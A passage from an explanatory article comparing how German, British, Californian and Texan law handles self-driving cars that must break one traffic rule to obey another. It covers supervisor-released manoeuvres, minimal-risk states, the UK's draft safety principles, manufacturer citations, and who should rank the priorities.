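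The car would stop behind the lorry and propose passing wide, and the supervisor could release that manoeuvre. If the supervisor told it to squeeze past, the car should refuse, because squeezing past would endanger the lorry driver. Under these duties, people's safety comes first, then the supervisor's decision, then the traffic rule, and then progress. The provision on releasing manoeuvres doesn't state whether a release makes the breach lawful, so the supervisor may still need an exception in the traffic rules or a defence.

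The rule is harder to apply at speed. A car that meets a no-overtaking sign halfway past a lorry can continue only by disobeying the sign, but stopping in the overtaking lane would be far worse. The current law's definition of a minimal-risk state helps here, because it is stricter than the bill's. The bill required a state that gave other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, the law now also protects the occupants and requires a standstill in the safest possible place, with due regard to traffic. A sensible reading would let the car finish overtaking before stopping there.

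The act follows the Ethics Commission on unavoidable harm. Human life takes priority over property, and the software may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The commission knew that a fixed priority for life could go wrong, for example if hitting a tanker caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to prevent the most harm in most cases. The act does not settle whether a car should save several people at the expense of one. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

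The stop rule was still in force when the research service finished its report on 28 May 2026. A government bill from early 2026 would mainly simplify the terms for Level 3. Level 4 vehicles may operate only in approved areas, and neither they nor Level 3 cars had reached the German market in significant numbers. The stop-and-ask procedure has therefore been little tested at scale. It also depends on supervisors answering quickly, which Waymo's staff could not do during the San Francisco blackout.

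In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom asks for a practicable reading, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles, of the duty to remove a vehicle in a minimal-risk state from the road without delay. Such a reading would spare companies some recovery costs, but a vehicle left longer in a motorway lane also poses a risk for longer.

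### Britain: ten principles without an order

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car passes the self-driving test only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". The act does not specify what the car should do when those two requirements conflict. The transport secretary must issue a statement of safety principles and have particular regard to it when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

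The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) contains a draft statement of ten principles, including obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, behaving predictably, minimising risk to occupants and other road users, and responding safely to instructions from the emergency services. The draft does not rank them, though a car that must mount the kerb to let an ambulance through could satisfy one principle only by breaching another.

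The safety standard gives some indirect guidance. A self-driving car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, who would probably pass the lorry once the road was clear. Under the draft, manufacturers should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. A default of stopping in fast lanes might cause such an increase even if it reduced injuries overall, because drivers behind would bear much of the risk.

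The department considered adding a numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because it expects too few self-driving cars on British roads in the short to medium term to produce statistically significant results. The shortage of data will also make it hard to judge from crash records whether a manufacturer has ranked two principles correctly, so early decisions will rest mainly on simulations, track tests and trials.

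The act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, and the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full framework to be in place by late 2027, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) reports. Until then, British manufacturers have a draft list of aims with no official ranking.

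### American states: the company receives the citation

American states write their own traffic laws, and some have had to decide whom the police can cite when nobody is driving. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) as the vehicle's operator for this purpose, even if the owner is nowhere near the car. In California, the law AB 1777 has allowed police since 1 July 2026 to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" rather than an ordinary traffic ticket. The notice goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can restrict a company's permits, as it did over freeways in November.

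These laws establish who is responsible for a breach, but not which rule the manufacturer should break first. The manufacturer sets the order and may learn from citations that it was wrong. This is roughly what happened with the school buses, when Waymo reversed the order of two rules after police issued citations. Correcting the order afterwards works for mistakes that are frequent and easy to see, but children were at risk while the evidence accumulated.

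Traffic citations may also encourage companies to favour stopping. An officer can easily identify a car that crosses a solid line, whereas the delay from a needless wait is spread over everyone in the queue. A company that wanted fewer citations would have a reason to make its cars wait, unless police also cited them for obstructing traffic.

### Who should set the priorities?

| | When every way forward breaks a rule | Who sets the order | Who may permit a breach in a single case |
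|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Stop and propose a manoeuvre | Legislators set the main priorities, manufacturers the details | A human supervisor, within limits |
| Britain (draft) | No fixed answer | Manufacturers, subject to the transport secretary's authorisation | Nobody named in the draft |
| California and Texas | No general order in the citation laws | Manufacturers, subject to state and federal regulators | Nobody named in the citation laws |

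Legislators have the best claim to settle priorities between people, because the people at risk can vote them out. Leon Kester, one of Reed's co-authors, wants legislators to enact the goal function and cars to do the best they can for road users within fixed boundaries. In Flinders University's *How robots can rule roads* (2021), he adds that society needs a way to evaluate the results and change the function. A goal function avoids the need to list every scenario in advance, but it contains weights, and small changes in the weights for the lorry example made the car squeeze past the driver. Legislators would need to see how the weights make cars behave in many test scenes before voting on them.

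Manufacturers understand their software best, but their interests can differ from the public's. In the experiment by Censi and colleagues, ranking the rules to reduce the company's liability led to the harder crash. The Ethics Commission wanted an independent body to review guidance on programming and a public agency to collect lessons from accidents. Such a body could set limits too detailed for a statute, such as how long a car may stand in a motorway lane before it must act.

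German law already requires vehicle keepers to store how often, and when, supervisors release alternative manoeuvres, and the authorities can demand these data. If supervisors release the same manoeuvre at the same place every day and nobody is harmed, regulators could use these data to write an exception that lets cars make the manoeuvre without stopping first.

An injured person should not have to prove which priority was wrong before receiving compensation, no matter who ranked the rules. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even when not at fault, and a defect in the automation generally does not excuse the keeper. The research service considers how to divide the cost of compensation between insurers and manufacturers the largest remaining liability problem.
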